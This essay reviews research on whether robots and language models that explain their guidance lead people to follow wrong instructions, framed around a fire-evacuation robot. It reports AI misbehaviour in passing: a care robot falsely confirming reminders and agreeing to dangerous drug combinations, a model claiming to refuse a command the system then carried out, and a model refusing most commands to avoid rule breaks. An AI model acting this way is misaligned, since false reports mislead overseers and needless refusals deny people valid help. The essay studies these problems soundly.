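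The set-up helped the English pupils notice the robot's mistakes. Whenever the robot was wrong, it apologised and read out the correct answer, and a researcher discussed the mistake with the class, so the children soon had good evidence that it made errors. Rutatola's pupils, by contrast, had just watched their robot solve five hard problems. The English pupils also had to judge the robot explicitly every time, which probably made them more critical than someone who only has to decide what to do next. Even pupils who spot a mistake may go along with it, as some of Rutatola's pupils did when they changed their answers despite knowing that the robot was wrong.

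Three of the four teachers in the Tanzanian study thought pupils could correct a robot, but only on problems they already knew how to solve. The figures from both classrooms fit that view. This is a problem for robots that guide people through unfamiliar buildings, because the people who most need directions can't check them.

### After the robot has visibly erred

A language model can supply reasons for a robot's mistakes as easily as for its answers. If the robot in the corridor sends people to the east stairs and they come back coughing, it might tell them that its sensor had failed. Would they follow it next time?

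In *What If It Is Wrong* (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023), people cooked two pretend recipes with a robot arm that handed them the ingredients. The robot was a supervisor that gave step-by-step instructions for some people and a subordinate that waited for requests for others. Once in each recipe, the robot handed over the wrong item, such as a mushroom instead of sausage, and then replaced it with the right one.

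The robot didn't comment on its mistake in the first recipe. In the second, it waited three seconds after the mistake and said, "Oops. I think I made a mistake". It then either promised to do better or explained that its vision system sometimes confused foods of the same colour. Between the two recipes, trust rose by 9.2 points on a 0 to 100 scale with the promise and 4.5 with the explanation (p = .020).

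The promise did better even though it contained less information. People could learn from the explanation when the robot was likely to fail again, but a promise from a robot arm is no evidence that it will improve. Every robot spoke up in the second recipe, so some of the rise in both groups may have come from people getting used to it.

In the same study, people started cooking with the wrong ingredient in 9 of 30 trials with the supervisor robot and in none of 35 with the subordinate. The researchers had excluded five people who didn't see the supervisor robot as being in charge and who might have been less obedient. But even if all five had refused in both of their trials, the figure would still be 9 in 40.

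Five of the nine had noticed the mistake and said so aloud, while the other four hadn't noticed it. One of the five asked, "What if it is wrong?" and put the mushroom in the pot anyway. The supervisor robot's instruction was enough to get people to comply, even though it gave no reason.

Eight of the nine cases came in the first recipe, when the robot said nothing about its mistake, so the count in the supervisor group fell from 8 of 15 people to 1 of 15 in the second. Karli and colleagues credit the robot's admission, which seems plausible, since several people were still hesitating over the ingredient when the robot made it. But the recipe without an admission always came first, so people had already seen the robot get something wrong before they started the second. Both versions of the message also began with the same admission, so the drop is weak evidence for the effect of explanations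 in particular. A robot can also only admit a mistake it has detected, and the robot in the corridor treats its floor plan as correct, so it would not detect its mistake.

Explanations may also stop working once a mistake has consequences for people. In *Exploring the Impact of Fault Justification in Human-Robot Trust* (Correia, Guerra and colleagues, 2018), people took turns with a NAO robot to solve shape puzzles on a touchscreen. During the third puzzle, the robot began to stutter and froze for 50 seconds. The game then resumed where it had stopped for some people and went back to the beginning for others. The robot either blamed a failure in its speech module or gave no explanation. The analysis covered 97 people, including a group whose robot never failed.

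| Average trust after the game | Robot explained the failure | Robot gave no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Game carried on | 88.9 | 82.6 |
| Game started again | 81.4 | 84.8 |

People whose robot never failed rated their trust in it at 90.9 on average. When the robot failed but the game carried on, an explanation brought trust back close to that level, and the 6-point gain over silence is unlikely to be chance (p = .033). When the failure made people lose their progress, the explanation didn't help, and the small drop in the table is well within chance. The evidence that the explanation's effect depends on how severe the failure is is borderline (p = .045), and even the "severe" failure only meant repeating a few puzzles. If the result holds more widely, an explanation won't restore people's trust in a robot that has sent them towards a fire.

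Correia and colleagues treat lost trust as something to repair, which makes sense if the robot works properly again. If the fault remains, people are safer trusting the robot less. Neither experiment followed the explanation with another wrong instruction, so neither shows whether people who accept a robot's excuse are easier to mislead next time.

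## Does a body or a confident voice add to the effect of the words?

People sometimes do more for a robot in the room than for the same robot on a screen. But in a simulated life-or-death task, people gave up their own judgement for both a life-sized humanoid and its projection, and the body made no detectable difference. Experiments on confident robots have also had mixed results. There is better evidence that people are worse at spotting errors in information they hear than in information they read.

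### A robot in the room

In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, a humanoid robot, either in the room or on live video, asked people to move books around. People cooperated readily both ways. But when the robot made the strange request to throw books into the trash, they complied more often if it was in the room, according to *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024).

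The strange request to throw a book away is a more useful test than an ordinary favour, which people readily do whether or not the robot is in the room. Still, a person might throw the book away out of politeness, or because they assume someone will retrieve it, without thinking that the robot has a good reason for asking.

*The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experimental works, also found that robots were more persuasive when physically present than on a screen. The survey tallied the direction of the effects but not their size, so we can't use it to estimate how many more people would take the east stairs if the robot directing them were physically present.

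Results on trust are more mixed. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, and another that found none between a robot and a smart speaker. After a failure, though, people in the second study were more willing to keep using the robot than the speaker. That would be a problem if the robot still had the wrong floor plan. But the paper also cites healthcare research in which people followed instructions from physical robots more than those from tablets.

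A humanlike shape hasn't reliably made people obey either. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites an experiment in which people complied more with a robot security guard when they saw it as more humanlike, but several others in which humanlikeness made no significant difference. Robots with authority had more influence in one study and less in another, so following Wagner's advice that evacuation robots should act with authority may not raise compliance as he expects.

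### A humanoid and its projection

Holbrook's team tested the effect of a body in a task where mistakes would supposedly kill children. The 135 participants, all students, played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The students said which symbol it had carried and how sure they were, heard a robot's opinion, chose again, and decided whether to fire a missile. They didn't find out during the task whether they had been right.

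The robot disagreed with the student in half of the rounds, regardless of who was right, so its opinion was no guide to the correct answer. Sixty-six students saw a physical humanoid, 1.75 metres tall, standing about two metres from their table. The other 69 saw an animated version projected at the same height. Both versions told students that the robot could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs.

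Students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but after the robot disagreed their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. They also reversed the decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of disagreements.

Holbrook and colleagues found no sign that the physical robot influenced identifications, missile decisions or confidence more than the projection did. Students did rate the physical robot as slightly more intelligent, at 4.09 against 3.86 on a five-point scale, and those who thought the robot intelligent gave in to it more. With fewer than 70 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a gap of several points, so it is stronger evidence against a large effect of the body than against a small one. The projection also moved, gestured and answered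 like the real robot, and the researchers suspect that this humanlike manner masked any effect of physical presence.

As in the circuit study, people gave in mostly when they were unsure. Students who reversed an answer were initially 49% confident in it on average, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs.

The robot told students its opinion, such as that it thought an image had contained an enemy symbol, but never gave its reasons. The experiment therefore can't show whether a body makes reasons more persuasive, but it does show how much an unexplained claim can sway people who can't check it.

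A second experiment moved the task online, with 423 American adults and three robots that appeared only on the screen.

| On-screen robot | How it gave its opinion | Identifications reversed when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Speech, facial expressions and gestures | 67.9% |
| Machine with cameras | The same speech | 68.9% |
| The same machine | Text box | 65.1% |

The researchers report modestly greater trust in the most humanlike robot than in the least. But the talking machine did at least as well as the humanoid, so any advantage seems to come from talking, not from looking human. Even that advantage is doubtful, because with about 830 to 880 disagreements per group, gaps of 3 or 4 percentage points could easily be chance in a simple comparison. The difference is significant in the team's own model, which also uses the rounds in which the robot agreed. The talking robots also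 reacted to people's choices while the text box did not, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare speech with text.

People did badly with every robot. When the robot disagreed with them, their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. Even random advice can push accuracy below chance when people start out fairly accurate. Someone who is right 65% of the time and switches answers in two thirds of cases, whether or not their first answer was right, ends up right 45% of the time.

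### Liking a robot and following it

Studies that compare a language-model robot with the same model in another form have mostly recorded people's opinions of them. Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, had 32 people use GPT-3.5 as a text chat, as a voice from behind a screen, and as a visible Pepper robot. Each person did one kind of task with all three: making drinks from instructions, haggling over second-hand goods, choosing what to pack for a trip, or writing a story with the model.

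People were more satisfied with the text chat than with the voice, and marginally more than with the robot. The researchers attribute this to the spoken versions mishearing and interrupting people. Ratings of likeability and intelligence did not differ significantly. The team also counted failures and measured how much people said or typed, but did not record how often people followed the model's advice.

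The participants' comments are more relevant to guidance. Most of those making drinks preferred the robot because they could ask questions aloud while they worked. One wanted to "impress the robot, because he is watching me". One of the story writers said they thought more with the text chat, because with the robot "I felt like I needed to respond right away". Under the same pressure, the woman in the corridor might set off before she had thought about what she had heard. But the groups had only eight people each, and writing a story is very different from following a robot's guidance.

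*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports another comparison, in which ten people with psychological training played stressed students and talked to a language model, presented either as a voice alone or as a virtual human on a screen. They rated their trust at 7.5 out of 10 for the voice alone and 7.05 for the virtual human, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few people. Some liked having a friendly face, while others found it distracting or distressing. Because the virtual human was only an image, the comparison is weak evidence about a robot standing in front of someone.

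Ratings of trust or liking are a poor substitute for a record of what people did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style, and found that their effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. In a second study, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to change behaviour such as signing a petition.

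A reason can therefore convince people without getting them to act. The gap between being convinced and acting may be smaller in a fire, since people who have to leave anyway need little extra effort to do what the robot says.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found a similar split in spoken conversations about feminism between a language model and 616 people. The model's flattering and accommodating manner affected how people experienced the conversation, but they found no association between this manner and changes of opinion. Because the model behaved this way with nearly everyone, there was little variation from which to detect an effect.

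### Sounding sure

The students who argued about circuits with a robot switched more often when it seemed certain, but an older study found the reverse. In *Uncertainty can increase explanatory credibility*, Khemlani, Gartenberg and colleagues (2013) had 38 students read puzzles aloud to a robot shown on a tablet. In one puzzle, regular aerobic exercise would strengthen James's heart, but he did not strengthen it. The robot then offered an explanation, such as that James was born with a heart defect, and the students said whether they agreed.

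For some students the robot looked wide-eyed and began with lines like "That's easy". For the rest it frowned and began with lines like "Hmm, that's a tough one". It gave the explanations in the same tone of voice to both groups. Students accepted 75% of the explanations from the uncertain robot and 63% from the confident one, a difference that is only just significant (p = .04).

In a second experiment, with 45 more students, the same pattern appeared for explanations but not for deductions, which follow strictly from the facts in the puzzle. Khemlani and colleagues suggest that hesitation makes a speaker seem to have thought hard and considered other possibilities. This would help an explanation more than a deduction, because an explanation is only one of several possibilities. But students accepted 87% of the deductions, so hesitation also had less room to increase acceptance.

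The conflict with the circuit study may come from differences in what people had to do. A circuit question has one right answer, and each student had already chosen an answer and would have to give it up to accept the robot's. In Khemlani's study, James's heart could have failed to strengthen for many reasons, and the students had not committed to any of them. The robots also expressed uncertainty differently. "That's a tough one" is a comment on the question, whereas the circuit robot's "I'm a little unsure" casts doubt on the answer. This difference in wording can't fully explain the conflict, because Khemlani's uncertain robot sometimes admitted that it didn't know for sure.

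Neither comparison included clearly wrong answers. The circuit robot was right whenever the researchers varied its confidence, and Khemlani's explanations were plausible guesses with no correct answer to check them against. So it remains unknown whether a confident manner leads people to accept more errors.

The robot's claim about the west stairs resembles both kinds of answer. It explains a fact the woman can't see, as the heart defect did, but it also supports an order, and she might take a pause to mean that the robot doesn't know the way out. A designer who adds hesitation to make people more careful might not succeed, and might even make the robot more convincing.

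A warm, humanlike voice may matter less than designers think. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. They then heard an AI recommend a diagnosis with a short reason, and chose again. The AI gave the same information in either an expressive voice, with audible breaths and hesitations, or a flat, mechanical one, each used for half of the cases.

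When the AI contradicted them, people changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time. This rate didn't differ significantly between the two voices, even though people rated the humanlike one as more trustworthy. This is another case where ratings didn't match behaviour. The estimate for changed diagnoses is imprecise, so the voice could still have had an effect that the experiment missed. Every recommendation was spoken and came with a reason, so we can't tell from the 45.7% how much the speech or the reason contributed.

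The 2025 study of robots and school shooters cites an experiment in which people complied more when a robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task, so a cheerful voice might be the wrong choice during a fire.

### What people lose by listening

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) gave 1,222 people the same information across two experiments. Each person heard it from a voice assistant, watched a chatbot type it out, or read it as an encyclopedia page. Half of the passages contained factual errors or contradicted themselves. In both experiments, the listeners' credibility ratings distinguished accurate passages from faulty ones less well than the encyclopedia readers' ratings did.

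Results for the chatbot were less consistent. In the first experiment, its readers were better than listeners at telling the passages apart. In the second, they were not, and they also did worse than readers of the encyclopedia page. Some of the problem may therefore come from the conversational format rather than sound. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* supports this, since people rated false health texts as more credible in a chatbot conversation than in an article, although both were written.

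A voice also seems to add credibility when people can still read the words. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 people used what they took to be a language model, which answered either in text alone or in text with speech. They rated the information as more accurate when they could also hear it. Sonja Utz, a co-author of Anderl's study, argues that a humanlike voice makes people feel they are dealing with an intelligent being, and that they then assume, as they would in conversation, that what they hear is true.

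It is less clear whether people give in to spoken arguments more often than to written ones. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that language models changed people's minds in both text and audio. But only 24 people took part in the audio version, and they also saw a transcript.

Someone who reads an explanation can go back over it and notice a contradiction, such as the one in the invented assistant Theta's population figures for Brazil and South America. Few people who heard those two figures once, several seconds apart, would do the division needed to notice it. *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025) tested eight people, who answered questions about images from spoken or written descriptions. They were faster and about 6% more accurate when reading, and when listening they needed a little over two replays on average to get the details.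 To hear an explanation again, the woman in the corridor would have to ask the robot to repeat it while a fire alarm was sounding.

Rereading matters less for a short sentence. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) cites research in which people remembered more of a short paragraph when they heard it, and more of a long passage when they read it. According to *Not the Same Protector* (2026), language models' spoken answers are much shorter than their written ones. A short explanation is easier to remember, but it contains fewer details that could reveal an error.

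A robot's speech has no links to sources, which were the most useful addition in the experiment with Theta. Smart speakers have the same limitation. IWM's *Dissertation on credibility in voice assistants successfully defended* (2026) describes Franziska Gaiser's research on how they often give information without visible sources. A robot could name its source aloud, such as a sensor on the west landing, but the woman would still have no quick way to look at the reading.

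A spoken explanation can leave people less time to check it than a written one, because listeners have to keep up with the speaker. Röthlingshöfer's team cites an experiment in which people disagreed more often with an AI's incorrect predictions when they had 25 seconds to decide than when they had 10. Listening to a reason takes up some of the time available to decide. While the woman listens, she pays less attention to the exit signs, the smoke and her colleagues' footsteps.

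Speech can also make a reason less persuasive. *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, by Kurt Munz, summarises a series of experiments he ran with Vicki Morwitz on more than 4,000 people. Listeners found it harder than readers did to use information that only makes sense by comparison. In one experiment, people trying to reorder snack bars that had sold out were offered a clearly better product. Most readers accepted it, but listeners were significantly less likely to, apparently because they couldn't keep track of its advantages.

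Stating the comparison outright helped, for example by telling people how many more grams of protein the new bar had than the old one. A robot's announcement that the east stairwell is at 22 degrees means little to someone who missed the figure for the west one. "The east stairs are cooler than the west stairs" gives her the comparison, but it would probably be just as easy to follow if it were false.

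## When would more compliance do more harm than good?

People also follow correct instructions more often when a robot gives reasons. If the east stairs are the safe ones, saying "the west stairs are too hot" may save someone who would otherwise have gone west. Whether a robot should give reasons therefore depends on how often it is wrong, and on how much harm comes from following a wrong instruction compared with ignoring a correct one.

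### Weighing the two effects

Let p be the chance that the robot's instruction is right. B is the cost when someone ignores a right instruction, and H is the cost when someone follows a wrong one. When the robot adds a reason, the share of people who follow right instructions rises by dR, and the share who follow wrong ones rises by dW. Reasons help on balance when

p × dR × B > (1 − p) × dW × H

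Solving for p gives the break-even point, below which reasons do more harm than good:

break-even p = (dW × H) / (dR × B + dW × H)

Nobody has published dR and dW for robots that give safety guidance, so this example uses figures from a quiz experiment by Kim and colleagues. In that experiment, explanations without sources raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 points (dR) and with wrong answers by 4.6 points (dW). If a robot gave 1,000 people one instruction each and was right 900 times, the same increases would lead 99 more people to follow a right instruction and about 5 more to follow a wrong one. Even if following a wrong instruction does nine times as much harm as ignoring a right one, the explanations would prevent 99 units of harm and add about 41, where one unit is the harm from ignoring one right instruction.

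| Source of the two rises | dR | dW | Break-even p if H = B | Break-even p if H = 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, answers without sources | 11.0 | 4.6 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Quiz, answers with and without sources pooled | 8.8 | 6.7 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Assumed equal | any | same as dR | 0.50 | 0.90 |

In the first row, with H = 9B, the robot's reasons do more good than harm even if it is wrong one time in five. But the pooled figures, which are more reliable, raise the break-even accuracy to 87%. The last row describes listeners who can't tell a good reason from a bad one, such as a visitor who has never seen either stairwell. For them, with H = 9B, reasons help only if the robot is right more than 90% of the time, which is also the accuracy above which always following the robot is better than always ignoring it.

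The quiz figures are only a substitute for evidence from a real fire, but the 22-point rise in the simulated evacuation can't show when more compliance does harm, because both exits there were equally good. Older research on automated aids offers a rough parallel. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a finding by Wickens and Dixon that an aid less than about 70–75% reliable can leave people worse off than no aid.

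The ratio of H to B depends on what the person would otherwise have done. If one stairwell is safe and the other deadly, ignoring a correct instruction is as bad as following a wrong one, so H = B. A ratio of nine fits a case where the robot steers people away from a slow but safe route towards a quicker one. Someone who ignores good advice then loses a minute, while someone who follows bad advice could die.

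Refusing a wrong instruction also helps only if the person then does something better. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered hard questions with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, people who adopted them were right 22.0% of the time, and people who rejected them were right only 28.9% of the time. The woman in the corridor has two choices, so refusing the east stairs sends her west, but a visitor lost among a dozen hospital corridors could refuse one wrong direction and take another.

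The relevant p is the robot's accuracy in situations where its explanation changes someone's mind, such as when a crowd is running the other way. This may be well below its overall accuracy. The inequality also leaves out the seconds a long explanation takes.

### How often is the robot right?

The useful tests for p are those in which a model directs people, but most safety tests of language-model robots measure what the model makes the robot do. A robot arm that shuts a microwave door on a cat has acted unsafely, but it has not given anyone wrong advice to follow or refuse.

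*Guide Me Out* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) describes the simulation closest to an evacuation. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, received a town map with every threat marked. At each turn it directed each simulated civilian to a neighbouring point on the map and gave a brief reason, such as that this was the safest direction away from the threats. Copies of the same model played the civilians. Every civilian started with a safe path to an exit and had 20 turns to reach one.

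When GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, guided civilians around stationary threats, 2.7% of those on an easy map ran into a threat and 79.0% got out. On a hard map, 2.3% ran into a threat, but only 57.7% got out, and the other 40.0% were still wandering when time ran out. Gonella and colleagues treat running out of time as an acceptable fallback because the civilian is unharmed, but it would not be acceptable in a burning building. The model's guidance on the hard map succeeded for about 98% of civilians if the wanderers count as successes and about 58% if they count as failures. Every break-even point in the last column of the table lies between those two figures.

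Both are success rates for whole journeys. A journey takes several instructions, so the chance that any single instruction is right could be higher. But the test also made the task easier, because the model could see the whole map and the threats didn't move, as a spreading fire would. With Gemma, a smaller model with downloadable weights, the share of civilians who ran into a threat on the easy maps rose from 15.7% to 45.6% when the threats moved. The team did not test GPT-5.4 with moving threats.

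Adding reasons may raise p as well as compliance, which complicates the calculation. In this simulation, 65.6% of civilians on the hard map got out when GPT-5.4 had to describe the nearest threats and exits before naming the next point, compared with 57.7% when it gave the short message. Composing the reasons first may have improved the instruction itself. However, the gap is borderline with 300 civilians per condition, and the longer format led to worse results for the two smaller models.

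Other tests suggest that models give plausible guidance more easily than correct guidance. *VLAN* (2026) scored route guidance from small open models for different kinds of user. The best model's guidance met the strict standard in 55.8% of cases for a walking humanoid, and in 18.3% and 7.5% for the other two groups, blind people and wheelchair users. It scored far higher on a looser measure of alignment, from 0.64 to 0.85 out of 1. *ChEmREF* (2025) compared models' advice on chemical emergencies with the official guidebook and found that answers were often broadly right but incomplete. A model might recommend protective equipment but leave out gloves or eye protection, and a single p can't capture advice that is only partly right.

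A robot can also be wrong every time about one thing. *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns* (Ranisch and Haltaufderheide, 2024) tested a commercial care app that ran ChatGPT on a Pepper robot. The app could not set medication reminders, but when testers asked for one in German, the robot confirmed it in all 154 completed runs of the simplest test and in 28 of 36 free conversations. In those 28, it also agreed to remind the user to take two drugs that interact dangerously, and gave no warning. Chat models the researchers had tried beforehand refused the same request in English but accepted it in German. The models are old now, but the test shows why an average can mislead. For a resident who relied on that robot to remind her to take her pills, p would have been close to zero, however well it answered other questions.

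### From spotting danger to acting safely

A robot can't warn people about a hazard it fails to recognise. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, turned hospital injury reports into short scenarios. The leading models of September 2025 picked the most likely injury from a written description 92.3% of the time, but the best of them judged whether a proposed action would reduce the risk only 74% of the time. A robot that tells people to take the east stairs has to make the second kind of judgement. The models also did worse with video than with text, and GPT-5 scored 40 points lower. *TSHA* (2026) concludes that the 22 vision-language models it tested can't yet assess indoor hazards reliably.

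Newer models are good at recognising danger when someone asks about it. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, showed twelve models household scenes in which a command would cause harm, such as closing a microwave with a cat in the door's path. Ten of them judged more than 87% of the commands risky. But the researchers did not ask the same question about safe scenes, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%, and we can't use this figure to estimate how often a robot's warning would be right.

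When the same models controlled a simulated robot arm, they caused harm in 37.4% of the hazardous episodes. GPT-6 Astra judged 89.0% of the commands risky but still caused harm in 39.2% of episodes. The models caused harm most often when the command sounded harmless and only the image showed the danger (49.7% of episodes, compared with 25.2% when the wording revealed it). A fire under the east stairs is also a danger that a robot would have to see, because the command wouldn't mention it.

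Because the figures for recognising a risk and acting on it differ so widely, neither can serve as p for spoken guidance. The test results collected in the survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) can't serve as p either. In those tests, six leading models controlling a robot arm caused harm in 9% to 77% of tasks. Adding a check against the current camera image reduced observed harm on the physical robot to zero for four of the six, so the result depends on the whole system, not just the model.

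A robot's words can also contradict its actions. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) had four small or older models direct a humanoid through sessions of 100 commands, mostly in text with invented sensor readings. The models had five safety rules, such as stopping when a person came within half a metre. Across 500 commands with the full conversation in view, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke them 4 times, GPT-4o-mini 19 times, and a small Qwen model 156 times. In one violation, GPT-4o-mini claimed to reject a command to move at half speed near a person, but the system carried it out, so anyone who believed the reply would have thought the robot was standing still.

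Showing that a robot is good enough would take many trials. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a standard formula for how much a run of successes can prove. By that formula, 29 trials without an error are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that a system is right at least 90% of the time, but showing that it is right at least 99% of the time takes 299. The trials would also have to resemble the situation that matters, because guiding 299 visitors to the cafeteria without an error would show little about how well the robot guides people in a fire.

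### Why better models don't settle the matter

Better models should give wrong instructions less often. As evidence, GPT-5.4 got far more simulated civilians out than the smaller models did. If a robot goes from being wrong 10% of the time to 1%, it will mislead fewer people unless at least ten times as many follow each wrong instruction, which is impossible if more than a tenth of people already do.

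But each remaining error may mislead more people, because they have had fewer chances to learn to doubt the robot. Experiments outside robotics support this well. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) had people look for a perfect T among similar shapes, helped by simulated software that drew a box around its choice. When the software was right very often, people became less likely to notice its mistakes. The researchers had planted the mistakes in carefully matched images, so people missed more of them because they were rare, not because they were harder to see.

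A good reputation has a similar effect. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from an AI that was right about 93% of the time. The researchers told them at some points that the AI was 95% accurate and at others that it was 70% accurate. When people were told the lower figure, their odds of a correct judgement were about 17% lower when the AI was right and about 44% higher when it was wrong. Doubting the AI thus helped people avoid its errors but also led them to reject good advice, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two claims. Kokje and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people made more mistakes when given wrong advice just after an error-free round with feedback. Jones and colleagues similarly found that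 a perfect record made students easier to mislead.

Lijo offers a theoretical reason why people who check a system's work may gain less safety from a better system than they expect. In his model, a worker checks until further checking would take more time than it is likely to save. Suppose finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600. The best checking time is then about 12 minutes if the system is wrong 10% of the time and about 4 minutes if it is wrong 2% of the time. The better system saves checking time, but in both cases about 0.85% of the work still contains an error. That share falls only once the system is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. A worker who thinks the system is ten times more reliable than it is lets up to ten times as many errors through.

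Lijo tested part of this only on AI reviewers, so it remains a theory for people. The theory fits a nurse who works with a hospital robot every day and can check a chart before acting. The woman in the corridor can't check at all, so a more accurate robot would make her safer directly.

The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. No experiment described here shows this in people, but results from Chang and colleagues hint at it. Claude Fable 5.2 was among the least harmful of the models that could do the tasks, with harm in 26.0% of episodes. In about two thirds of those harmful episodes, its notes showed that it had seen a danger and tried to work around it, compared with 16.3% of harmful episodes across all twelve models. In one case it placed medicine next to a baby while noting that it was "staying clear of the baby". A bystander might find such a note reassuring. But the models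 wrote the notes after choosing their actions, and the researchers did not test whether the notes would persuade anyone.

### When people ignore good guidance

When a robot gives no reasons, some people aren't persuaded to follow its correct instructions, which can be just as dangerous as overtrust. In the study of hard questions, people adopted only 77.0% of the AI's correct suggestions. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect machines to be perfect and overreact to the first mistake.

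*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes how ignoring a mostly reliable aid can do harm at sea. In an earlier study, students used an aid that was right 87% of the time to steer a simulated ship away from collisions. They followed its recommendations 71% of the time, so at least 16 of every 100 recommendations were correct but ignored. When students followed the aid, their ship passed the other ship at more than twice the distance as when they didn't, although they may have ignored it more often in situations that were harder anyway.

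The students resisted most when the advice went against what they had learned. The usual rule is to turn right and pass behind the other ship, and students followed 89% of recommendations to turn right but only 63% of those to turn left. A robot faces the same resistance when it directs people away from the entrance they used, though there may be good reason to send them another way.

Pharmer's team then built the collision rules into the aid's calculations and explained this to a new group of students before they started. Compliance rose and the ships passed at safer distances. The aid and the explanation changed together, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. Still, it is an example of the gain dR stands for, in a task where ignoring good advice led to near misses.

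*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even a fallible adviser can make people safer if its mistakes differ from theirs. If a person and a robot each miss one hazard in five, their lapses are independent, and either can raise the alarm, together they miss only one in 25. If the person stops looking and relies on the robot, they miss one in five. Persuasive explanations could encourage that reliance, but a person who ignores the robot entirely also misses one in five.

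Making a robot more cautious won't necessarily help. In tests by Bajrami and colleagues, a larger Qwen model avoided breaking any rules by refusing 62% of commands outright. A guidance robot that was equally cautious would warn people away from safe exits. Matzen and colleagues cite research in which people complied less with systems that raised false alarms than with systems that missed things, so a robot that gave too many needless warnings could lead people to ignore a real one.

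## Can a robot give reasons that help people reject wrong guidance?

A robot can probably help people reject wrong guidance if it gives a reason they can check on the spot. On screens, people have also rejected more wrong answers when a language model argued both sides, or when an AI raised doubts about its own answer when they trusted it most. Those methods need more time and more knowledge of the listener than a robot has in a fire. The evidence comes from quizzes, diagnoses and videos, and none of it comes from a robot giving wrong directions in an emergency.

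### Arguments on both sides

When a robot argues only for its own instruction, listeners have to think of the objections themselves. One remedy is to have the robot give the objections too. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tried this with ChatGPT in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They recruited 80 people online, in five groups of 16, and each person judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims were hard because their writers had drawn them from Wikipedia to fool people.

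One group saw ChatGPT's verdict on each claim, with an explanation. These verdicts were right 78% of the time. Another group saw no verdict, only one argument that the claim was true and one that it was false. The table shows how often each group's answers matched ChatGPT's verdicts, including the group that didn't see them.

| What people saw with the claim | Matched when ChatGPT was right | Matched when ChatGPT was wrong | Discrimination (points) |
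|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% | 10 |
| Verdict with one-sided explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 44% | 29 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 |

Arguments on both sides cut agreement with wrong verdicts by 21 points and agreement with right ones by 14, compared with the one-sided explanation. On these figures, if following a wrong instruction is as bad as ignoring a right one, two-sided arguments are better only when the system is right less than 60% of the time. If following a wrong instruction is nine times as bad, they are better up to an accuracy of about 93%.

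The two-sided group saw no verdict, so people in it may have agreed with fewer wrong answers simply because nobody had told them the answer. This makes the comparison flawed for anyone designing a guidance robot, because a robot that argues for both staircases and recommends neither is not giving guidance.

People who read both sides most often said they had picked the stronger argument. Others noticed that ChatGPT couldn't make a case for the wrong side. When asked to refute the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, it wrote that Neptune has 14, "contradicting the claim". But it could also invent evidence, as when it defended a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre by moving him from fifth to third in the all-time ranking for wins. Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and a newer model would probably leave fewer clues as obvious as the one about Neptune's moons.

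Palod's small 2026 trial also gave promising results for two-sided explanations, but people in both experiments could reread the arguments. Someone listening to a robot has to remember the first argument while hearing the second, and Munz and Morwitz found that listeners struggle with comparisons. Two full arguments are too much to follow in a corridor, but a robot could still give an instruction and one reason to doubt it.

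### Doubts for people who trust too much

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested an AI that did roughly that, but only for people who seemed to need it. Members of the public each answered 30 science questions with two options, and doctors each worked through 30 problems, choosing among four diagnoses. For each problem, people gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of ten.

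The simulated AI was right about 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence. Doctors accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

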